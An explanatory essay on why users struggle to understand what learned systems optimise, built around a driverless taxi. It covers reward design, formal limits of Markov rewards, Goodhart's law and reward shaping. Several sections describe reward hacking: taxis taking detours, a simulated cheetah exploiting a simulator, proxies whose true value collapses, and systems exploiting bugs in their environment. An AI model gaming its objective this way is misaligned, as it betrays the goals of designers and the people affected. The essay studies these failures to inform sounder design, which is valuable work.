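# Why end users struggle to understand the objectives that learned systems optimise

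## Stating a goal as an optimisation problem

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the program scores well on a quantity that a person has chosen. The objective of a learning system is the mathematical quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise or minimise. Different fields have different names for much the same thing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists "return" in reinforcement learning, "cost" in control theory, "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms and "utility" in utility theory. A cost is a score with the sign flipped, so minimising a cost amounts to maximising the corresponding score.

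RPI's *Optimization*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard form of an optimisation problem as "minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ C". Here x is whatever one can change, f is the objective, which the form leaves unspecified, and g(x) ≤ C is a limit that every solution must respect. The slides' examples include allocating people to jobs, choosing an autonomous car's next control action and finding the parameters of a neural network.

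People often claim that users of learned systems cannot understand what the systems optimise, and that this makes it harder to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong. Testing this claim requires some vocabulary and an example.

### A driverless taxi

Suppose a company wants a driverless taxi to take passengers where they ask to go, safely and smoothly. A computer can't maximise that goal as stated, so a designer writes a rule that gives the taxi 1 point for each kilometre it drives and deducts 20 points if it crashes. A normal 10 km trip scores 10 if it goes well and 5 − 20 = −15 if the taxi crashes halfway. A taxi that never leaves its parking space scores 0.

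The taxi's rule covers only distance and crashes, which leaves out most of the goal. Knox and colleagues list what a full account of good driving might include: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Even the distance in the taxi's rule is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer cares about, because people hire a taxi to reach a destination.

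*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer might turn a verbal goal into a number more carefully, also using examples from driving. The designer lists everything the task seems to involve and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, avoiding tolls because it saves money, and driving smoothly because it spares passengers discomfort. Each underlying aim then needs a measurable stand-in. Time and money are easy to measure. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk for collisions and a passenger-satisfaction score for discomfort. The designer then discards redundant measures and asks someone to choose between pairs of imaginary trips. The designer uses those choices to set the weights, which determine how much each measure counts relative to the others.

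A goal's meaning can change when the designer chooses how to measure it. If peak acceleration stands in for collisions, a taxi that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child scores badly, while a slow scrape along a parked car barely affects the score. If an aim has no measurable stand-in, Shi and Knox advise the designer to break it into smaller aims or consider redefining it. This advice is practical, but it also means that the goal can change to suit what can be measured.

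Some aims are hard to state precisely, even before anyone tries to express them as a number. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can but not to "cut in". Learner drivers spend much of their training on such special cases. The paper lists the lack of a machine-readable equivalent as an open problem.

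### The taxi in symbols

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives points, and changes its behaviour so as to collect more of them. To put the taxi in its notation, cut the trip into steps of one kilometre. At each step the taxi is in some situation, or state, s; it takes an action a; and it arrives in a new state s′. The reward function R gives a number, the reward, to each step:

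R(s, a, s′) = 1 × (kilometres driven) − 20 × (crashes)

The 1 and the 20 are the weights. Only their ratio matters because, as Shi and Knox explain, multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no preference. Weights of 5 and 100 would favour the same driving. With either pair, one crash cancels 20 km, or two normal trips.

The return G is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, in this case a trip of n steps:

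G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the taxi chooses its action in each state. Traffic varies, so the same policy can produce a clean trip on Monday and a crash on Tuesday, and training aims at the average:

choose π to maximise J(π) = E[G]

The E stands for expected value, which is an average over all possible trips, with each trip weighted by its probability. The goal is to find the way of driving with the highest average score per trip. A policy that always completes its 10 km scores 10. A policy that crashes halfway on one trip in ten scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−15) = 7.5. The second policy rightly scores lower than the first, but it also scores far higher than a parked taxi, which scores 0. Few passengers would agree that it is better than a parked taxi.

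This way of working assumes the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number (quoted in Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025, *Goals vs. Rewards*).

Many systems add a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is unchanged. With γ = 0.8, a crash at the end of the tenth kilometre subtracts about 2.7 points instead of 20, because the penalty arrives nine steps late. The ten kilometres add about 4.5 points, so the trip's return is 1.8, and driving off and crashing on arrival scores higher than staying parked. Without discounting, the same trip scores −10. A discount factor of 0.8 per kilometre is not especially harsh. A taxi that chooses an action ten times a second at 36 km/h takes 1,000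 steps to cover a kilometre, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which looks close to 1, shrinks a point one kilometre ahead to about 0.00004.

Knox and colleagues report that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount future reward because it helps training, although the usual view is that a task with a natural end needs no discounting. From here on, the taxi example does not discount future reward (γ = 1).

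### Goal, objective and measure

People who ask what a system is "for" may mean the designer's goal, the objective that training maximises, or the number others use to judge the finished product. For the taxi, the goal is safe and easy travel and the objective is the expected return. Others may judge it by miles per disengagement or miles per collision, neither of which is used in its training. Knox and colleagues describe how California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. The department also requires a report on every collision, from which people sometimes calculate miles per collision. A nervous safety driver who takes over often will worsen the first figure and may improve the second.

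Both are performance measures. A performance measure is any number people use to judge how well a system does, whether or not they also train the system on it.

The objective also differs from the goal when designers reward means as well as ends. Learning is slow when points are rare, so a designer might give the taxi an extra 0.1 points per kilometre for keeping to the middle of its lane. Reward shaping means adding such extras to speed up learning, not because the designer wants the rewarded behaviour for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes many recorded cases in which hand-written reward functions mixed ends with means and had unintended consequences. A reader could not tell from the formula whether the company cares about lane position or the designer added the lane term only to speed up learning.

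The same split runs through systems that sort things instead of acting. A classifier assigns each input to a category: software behind the taxi's camera might decide whether a frame shows a pedestrian. Designers usually train a classifier to minimise a loss, a penalty that shrinks gradually as the answers improve, and then describe the result to other people in different numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right.
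- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really belong to the category.
- Recall is the share of cases in the category that the classifier flags.

If 10 frames in 100 show a pedestrian and the software flags 12 frames, 9 of them correctly, its accuracy is 96%, its precision 75% and its recall 90%. Software that never flags a frame would still be 90% accurate, but its recall would be zero. A data scientist describes the same problem in Vogelsang and Borg (2019), *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*: if a tenth of the entries in a dataset are errors, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate, and recall would be the better measure.

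*A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a review of research, finds that developers generally state requirements for learned components in terms of optimisation, which are new to many stakeholders. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees said that customers do not understand these terms. Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly complain that developers often specify machine-learning applications by optimisation and efficiency measures instead of requirements related to stakeholders' needs.

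### The people involved

How much of all this a person can inspect depends on their role.

| Role | In the taxi example | What this person can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The engineer who writes the reward function | The formula, the weights, the training runs |
| Customer | The taxi company that buys the software | Test results, contract targets, the supplier's documents |
| End user | The passenger, who did not build the system and has no training in machine learning | The app, the ride, the advertising |
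| Affected person | A cyclist or pedestrian near the taxi | A few seconds of driving |
| Auditor | An inspector or outside expert who checks the system | Whatever law or contract obliges the company to hand over |

The line between users and other affected people is not sharp. A passenger in an automated vehicle, for example, becomes an affected person when she gets out. Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose list of stakeholders includes designers, owners, users, third parties and regulators, ask in what ways pedestrians might count as passive users of automated vehicles. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes "unintended users" among the people with an interest in a system's reliability.

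Auditors vary most in what they can see. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to state, among other things, what the provider designed the system to optimise and how much each parameter matters. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes this documentation as a key item in the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. The firm says it should inform national authorities and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, but does not mention the passenger or the cyclist.

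### What it means to understand an objective

Even if the passenger gets hold of the taxi's formula, she might understand it in one sense but not at all in another.

An end user might be able to explain that a taxi's objective rewards kilometres and penalises crashes, and that one crash cancels 20 km. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes testing this ability by asking people which features a robot takes into account and how much weight it gives each one.

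Predicting the behaviour an objective produces is a different ability from understanding its terms. The taxi's reward function has no term for arriving. If a 15 km route leads to the same address as the 10 km one and is no more dangerous, the policy with the highest return takes the detour. The passenger can see every term she needs to predict this, but she has to combine them with a map. Sanneman and Shah would test her by asking her to pick the best of several trajectories or produce the best one herself, and would score her attempt by the share of the best possible return it earns. If she draws the direct route, she gets 10/15, or about 0.67. They warn that people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

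*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) tests the two abilities with separate questions. Participants see a grid shaded by the value of each square. In one question they rank the squares by importance, and in another they give the path that collects the most reward. Rani and colleagues define the prediction task as deciding, given a description of the domain, an objective and a sequence of states and actions, whether an optimal solution could produce that sequence. They treat writing an objective as a separate problem.

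Even a passenger who foresees the detour may not object to it. To notice where an objective departs from the goal, a person must know the goal as well as the formula. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplify reward functions so that people can inspect them for deviations from what the user intended. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for auditing reward functions learned from people. Noticing such departures is probably the ability that matters most for accountability, where someone must explain and justify a system's conduct to others who can question it and impose consequences. It is also the hardest ability to score, because someone must first decide whose goal counts, and the passenger, the taxi company and the cyclist would not all name the same one. Knox and colleagues found no research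 on how to measure how well an objective fits the interests of the people it affects.

The claim is that turning a goal into a mathematical objective leaves end users unable to understand what a system optimises, and that accountability suffers as a result. Researchers disagree about the first part. Shi and Knox describe reward design as largely restricted to experts, and add that the experts get it wrong too. Rani and colleagues found that, on simple tasks, people without AI expertise could specify and interpret reward functions as well as they could use plain goals, though they much preferred the goals. But those participants could see the objective, which a taxi passenger normally can't.

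## Formal results on what is lost when a goal becomes a number

Even a passenger who could read the taxi's objective would see only what the designer had managed to express as a number. Researchers have proved that some goals cannot be expressed this way, and that others can be only if the objective becomes harder to read.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis that every goal comes down to a sum of rewards. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is one exact policy, the hypothesis is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give +1 whenever the system takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. But this reward function only lists the right action in every state, so it is no easier to read than the policy.

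Designers usually have something looser in mind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning system, Bob, to do a task but can send him only a reward function. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible runs. For each of these, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward function, meaning one in which the reward for a step depends only on that step, as in the taxi's rule.

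A small example shows why. Suppose the taxi passes two pedestrian crossings on every trip. After stopping at one, it shows a white or green light to tell people they may cross. Either colour would do, but the taxi should use the same one at both crossings. Let w₁ and g₁ be the rewards for white and green at the first crossing, and w₂ and g₂ those at the second.

| Lights shown | Acceptable? | Return |
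|---|---|---|
| White, white | Yes | w₁ + w₂ |
| Green, green | Yes | g₁ + g₂ |
| White, green | No | w₁ + g₂ |
| Green, white | No | g₁ + w₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to w₁ + g₁ + w₂ + g₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the designer can't make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies, white-white and green-green, tie for the best score, the two mismatched policies must average that same score. Neither can exceed it, so both equal it. White and green are then both optimal choices at each crossing, whatever is chosen at the other.

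Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this case, in which the system should take a different action in each state. They also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some reward function only if listing the permitted actions for each state, independently of the other states, describes the set completely.

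Such tasks are not rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, which would matter to a company that sells the same taxi in several cities.

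### Which goals fit

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which goals a Markov reward function can express. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, which are possible sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles on those histories. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under risk, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

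| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A passenger cannot compare a safer trip with a cheaper one, and is not indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A committee prefers fast to cheap, cheap to smooth, and smooth to fast |
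| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects does not change which is better | A fixed limit on crash risk |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No saving of time justifies any chance, however small, of killing someone |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step | The two lights must match |

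If a preference satisfies all five, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the taxi's return again, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

A fixed limit on crash risk can violate independence. Suppose the taxi company wants to cover as many kilometres as possible while keeping the risk of a crash at or below 1%. It prefers a plan that covers 10 km with no risk to one that covers 12 km with a 2% risk, because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi carries out its plan or stays parked. The first plan then averages 5 km with no risk, and the second averages 6 km with a 1% risk, which the limit allows, so the company prefers the second. No expected total of rewards can reproduce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that constrained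 problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally well conclude that their notion is too narrow, since "as far as possible within a safety limit" is an ordinary thing to want. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes this second view, arguing that bodily drives such as thirst set minimum levels for the animal to meet, not terms for it to maximise.

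*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must also accept that designers can encode only goals whose parts people can always compare and measure on a common scale. This is a strong assumption for a taxi that serves a company, a passenger and a cyclist.

### Adding memory

The designer can fix the problem of the matching lights simply by adding the colour that the taxi last showed to the state. The second crossing then becomes two states, and the designer can give a point for white in one and for green in the other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, showed that enlarging the state in this way resolves such cases. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an earlier paper, presents a way to automate this. The designer writes the goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the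 order of events, and an algorithm adds whatever memory the state needs.

Bowling and colleagues show that any preference satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms can be represented by a reward function in which the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the value of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so a system or an observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate it.

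The enlarged rule is also harder for people to understand. Under it, a green light earns a point on some trips and nothing on others, and a pedestrian who sees the taxi at one crossing can't tell which, even if they know the formula. To check that the lights match, the taxi needs to remember only one colour. But twenty crossings allow 2²⁰, or just over a million, sequences of lights, and a wish that could depend on the whole sequence would need a reward function that distinguishes all of them. A wish written in temporal logic can stay short even when the state that an algorithm builds from it is huge, so how well outsiders understand the objective depends heavily on which of the two a company shows them.

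Designers keep using single-step rewards despite these limits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has to do with what they make easy to compute, and little of it with what they can express.

### Adding up the aims

Different outcomes can produce the same weighted sum, even when the goal satisfies every axiom. The taxi's return of 10 can mean ten kilometres without incident or thirty kilometres and a crash. The weights may also have little justification. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car that hits street furniture should lose 10 points, 100 or 1,000,000, and find no principled answer.

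A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that people might want. Suppose the taxi has three driving styles, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. If speed has a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w, the styles' totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the balanced style is never chosen. A user who moved a slider between "speed" and "comfort" would see the taxi switch abruptly from one extreme to the other in the middle, and might reasonably assume that it had no balanced style.

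The sum can be defended. A taxi that alternates between the two extreme styles averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced style's (4, 4) on both aims, so a company that cares only about averages over many trips is right to reject the balanced style. But a passenger who takes one trip gets an extreme. Mannion and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether the designer should judge the average outcome, or judge each outcome and then average the judgements. If the judgement is the lower of the two scores, alternating gets 5 by the first method and 0 by the second, while the balanced style gets 4 by both. They recommend the second method where safety matters most, as in choosing a medical treatment.

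Besides taking the lower score, another way to replace a weighted sum is to keep several scores and set a minimum for each, which is enough to express the wish for matching lights. The first score gains a point for white at the first crossing and loses one for white at the second, and the second score does the reverse. Matching lights score 0 on both, and a mismatch scores −1 on one of them, so the wish becomes a rule that neither score may fall below 0. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no chance, has a list of rewards that characterises it. Few pedestrians, though, would recognise the wish in those two scores. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping the reward function and letting goals and constraints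 guide the planning directly, arguing that maximising reward "destroys interpretability".

The best-known dispute over single rewards began when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. For example, a system that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues considered a single number general enough because it can represent weighted combinations of aims, and they treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

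In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single number is a special case of a list of numbers, with only one entry. They pointed to compromises that no weighting of the aims would select, like the balanced driving style, and to strict priorities, where no gain on a lesser aim makes up for a loss on a greater one. They granted that one reward might be enough for learning, imitation and basic language. But they read the pebble example as a warning, because a system that will do anything for pebbles resembles the imaginary machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

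To some extent the two papers address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what maximising a reward could produce, and their answer could be right even if no designer found the reward for a particular goal. Vamplew and colleagues are more concerned with what people should build. Their argument about explanation bears most directly on users. After an accident, a system with one objective can report only that its action had the highest expected reward, whereas one that keeps its objectives separate can report which trade-off it made and what would have happened under another. Mannion and colleagues also expect people to understand separate scores more easily, but neither their paper nor the one by Vamplew and colleagues tests this on users.

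### Leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens to the things an objective leaves out. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The system maximises an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

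If the system settles in a final state, every attribute that the objective does not mention will be at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses illustrative starting scores and assumes that no score can fall below 0.

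| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The real value rises at first and then falls below where it began, even though the objective rises throughout. Anyone who judged the system midway would have concluded that the objective was good.

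The loss in the table is modest because the scores stop at 0. In the paper's main theorem, the person ends up below any given level of value, but only under two conditions. The minimum for an unmentioned attribute must be low enough, and pushing the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or requires a larger sacrifice. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and the system never stops.

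Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relax some of these assumptions. If the system must leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, a suitably chosen objective rises only when the real value does. If people can replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most to them, they can make a series of small improvements, as long as the system moves slowly enough and does not waste resources. Both remedies require someone to know what the objective leaves out. The taxi's formula lists only kilometres and crashes, so a passenger who reads it has to think of the noise at night herself.

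*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that pays someone for results. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, no court could verify some conditions, or they plan to renegotiate once they know more. The paper finds counterparts to all of these reasons in reward design and calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

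Yet people work under incomplete contracts all the time. If a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, and she knows that she would lose money or damage her reputation if she broke the vase. A robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes has no such term. A layperson who reads its reward function may supply the term without noticing, because that is how she reads other agreements. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define a reward for every possible pairing of input and output.

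A low weight or a missing term in an objective can also mislead readers, because it is poor evidence that the designer doesn't care about something. According to the economics of contracts, paying teachers by test results encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a flat salary can be better. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a deliberately weak reward for speed if designers can't reliably reward cooperative driving.

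### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers relied on them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. This is too strong as a universal law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that more optimisation is not always worse. However, a correlation between proxy and goal does not guarantee that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal.

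Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward function, the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

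Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. A designer might conclude that small omissions are harmless.

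That conclusion fails once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy that seemed safe now ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that act at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies as equal. This is because the expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward function as a slope that rises steadily in one direction across the space of points. If two slopes rise in different directions,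 some step goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because they still fill a small region that contains such a step.

A finite list of policies leaves gaps between the points, so the two slopes can differ slightly without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that for finite lists there is always a proxy that is safe but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the points must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, but finds no such exception for finite lists in that case.

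The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues a very good policy, even one that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable under this definition because it would give no credit for solving climate change.

Later work has looked for weaker conditions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the observation that designers choose proxies by imagining typical behaviour. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy achieves. For example, when human taxi drivers take direct routes, kilometres driven look like an excellent proxy for progress, but the correlation breaks once a system discovers detours. Laidlaw and colleagues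 proved that penalising a system for straying from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true return. Such penalties improved results in all of their test environments, which included simulated traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. In real use, though, nobody can calculate the correlation exactly without knowing the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition and proves that optimising its repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy.

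Two other papers are about when optimising a flawed proxy stops helping. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a high score is still evidence of a good outcome if very large errors in the proxy are rarer than very good outcomes. If such errors are more common, further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, even a crude proxy can bring improvement if the system's capabilities are limited enough. In both papers, the same formula can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so nobody can tell which from the formula alone.

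### Optimal policies and trained systems

Most of these theorems describe the highest-scoring policies, or show that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training produces one particular policy, and often not the best one. Practically any hand-built proxy is hackable by the strict definition, but Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

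Imperfect training can also hide a flaw in the objective. In Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulation of a running animal, improved optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. In other experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A system may behave well in testing only because it has not yet found a higher-scoring policy that behaves badly.

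The theorems also take the environment as given. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes cases in which the scoring rule was reasonable but the system exploited a bug or an omission in its training environment, which nobody could have found by studying the reward function. The results on proxies assume that there is a single true reward to compare the proxy with. None of the proofs models a person who reads the objective. They establish that a designer can't express certain wishes in certain formulas, but whether a pedestrian would notice that a wish is missing would have to be tested by experiment.

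## Formal results on why an objective does not show the behaviour it produces

Suppose the taxi company publishes its reward function with every weight. A passenger who reads it still can't tell how the taxi will drive, because that also depends on the discount factor, the roads, how hard the best policy is to find, and what the system learned in training. She also can't assume that a competitor's taxi will drive differently just because its reward function looks different.

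### Different formulas, same behaviour

The taxi's 0.1 points for keeping to its lane are an example of reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

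F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the discounted extras:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The system can't choose its starting state, so the added rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policies are best.

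For example, in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, a robot starts in A and gets 10 points for reaching C, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the designer sets Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 8 and Φ(C) = 0.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4 | −4.4 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |

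| Route | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 5 |
| A, B, A, B, C | 7.29 | 3.29 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | −4 |

Shaping lowers every return by 4, the potential of the starting cell, so the direct route still has the highest return. But someone who read only the shaped rewards would see that entering B gives a higher reward than entering C, and might well conclude that the designer wanted the robot in the middle of the corridor.

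Setting the potential of end states to zero matters when there is more than one end state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000, entering them earns 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ respectively, so entering the worthless one earns more whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

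Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form will change the best policies in some environment. Suppose the corridor's designer gives 3.2 points for each step from A to B but leaves out the deductions. A robot that goes straight to C now scores 12.2, while one that shuttles between A and B forever scores 16.8. The safe version of the corridor gives the same bonus and differs only in its deductions, which look unnecessary. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Published reward functions for driving also contain unsafe extra rewards.

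The theorem covers only the best policies, so two systems with equivalent formulas can behave differently if training stops before either finds its best policy. Some designers also change the extra rewards during training. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive methods and considers it an open question how fast the rewards can change without making learning unstable. If a company used such a method and published its final formula, readers would see only the last of many formulas used in training.

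Shaping is one of several ways to change a reward function without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes others, including moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the taxi meets a red or a green light with equal probability at every junction. A formula that adds 50 points for each red light and deducts 50 for each green one would look absurd, but the two terms cancel on average, so the best policy ignores them.

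### Same formula, different behaviour

This last disguise leaves the best policy unchanged only while half the lights are red. If the city changes their timing so that 60% are red, each junction becomes worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 points, as much as ten kilometres of driving. The best policy is then to seek out traffic lights, even though the formula has not changed.

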